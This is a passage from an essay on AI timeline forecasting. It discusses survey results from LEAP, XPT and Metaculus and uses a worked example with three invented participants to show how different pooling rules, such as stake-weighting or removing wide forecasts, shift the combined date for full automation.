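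Even forecasters who rely heavily on benchmarks have to decide what score would be enough. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) forecasts when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months, partly because the length of tasks that AI could complete was growing faster. He also cut the task length he thought necessary from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If task lengths double every four months, as he estimates, that judgement alone brings the date forward by about six months.

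Questions about how useful AI is might better separate people who expect short timelines from those who expect long ones. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has suggested that models become more impressive as fast as the first group predicts, but more useful only as fast as the second group predicts. Epoch AI thinks the AI Digest results largely support this, with revenue as a possible exception. Combined revenue at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI grew about 4.8 times in 2025, faster than either group seems to have expected.

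Forecasters treat recent progress as relevant to the long run. LEAP asked the same people in mid-2025 and again in spring 2026 how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where 8 is the technology of a century, like electricity, and 9 is the technology of a millennium, like agriculture. Experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The larger change among superforecasters makes sense because they had underestimated AI more.

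In 2030, the XPT will be able to score a forecast of AGI itself, based on whether Bostrom has affirmed that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and AI experts gave it 9%. The two groups' scores will clearly differ only if he has, because otherwise their squared errors will be 0.0001 and 0.0081.

### One spread of timelines under different rules

Adamczewski's figures can show how much a pool's answer would depend on its rules. Suppose three people join a pool on when full automation will become feasible, and their forecasts match the quartiles and median he reports. (In the survey, the person at the lower quartile for 2048 may not be the person at the lower quartile for 2103, so these three participants are invented even though their numbers are not.)

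| Participant | By 2048 | 2049–2103 | Later or never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Middle | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Late | 1% | 24% | 75% |

The next table combines them in several ways. The last column is the date when the combined chance reaches 50%, assuming it rises in a straight line between 2048 and 2103.

| Rule | By 2048 | By 2103 | Even-odds date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 27% | 68% | 2079 |
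| Median | 20% | 80% | 2076 |
| Stakes: early $60, middle $30, late $10 | 42% | 87% | 2058 |
| Stakes: early $10, middle $30, late $60 | 13% | 49% | After 2103 |
| Stakes set as under WALLA | 27% | 64% | 2082 |
| Middle participant removed | 31% | 63% | 2082 |
| Late participant removed | 40% | 90% | 2059 |

Stakes have the largest effect on the pooled date. The forecasts are the same in the third and fourth rows, but the date moves by more than 45 years. If the early participant works at an AI company and has more money to risk, the pool's published date will be close to that person's own forecast.

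The WALLA row assumes that all three participants treat their own forecasts as correct for both dates. Like the two confident camps in the ten-person panel, the early and late participants would stake much more than the middle one, in this case over twice as much each. Their extra weight roughly cancels out, and the result is nearly the same as it would be without the middle participant.

The effect of removing the widest forecast first depends on how the organiser measures width. If the widest forecast is the one that spreads its probability most evenly over the three periods, the organiser would remove the middle participant. This lowers the chance of automation between 2049 and 2103 from 41% to 32% but moves the even-odds date by only three years. If the widest forecast is the one with the most years between its quartiles, the organiser would instead remove the late participant, whose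 lower quartile is 2103 and who may have no upper quartile. The even-odds date would then be 20 years earlier than with equal weights.

The second rule would probably have the same effect in a real pool, because people who expect AGI later tend to give wider ranges. The middle half of the Metaculus forecast covers about 17 years around a median of 2033, while the middle half of the median LEAP expert's forecast covers 26 years around 2050. In the XPT, superforecasters expected advanced AI later than experts did, and their 90% range was wider, at 85 years compared with 68. An organiser who removed wide ranges to get rid of vague answers would mostly remove people with long timelines.
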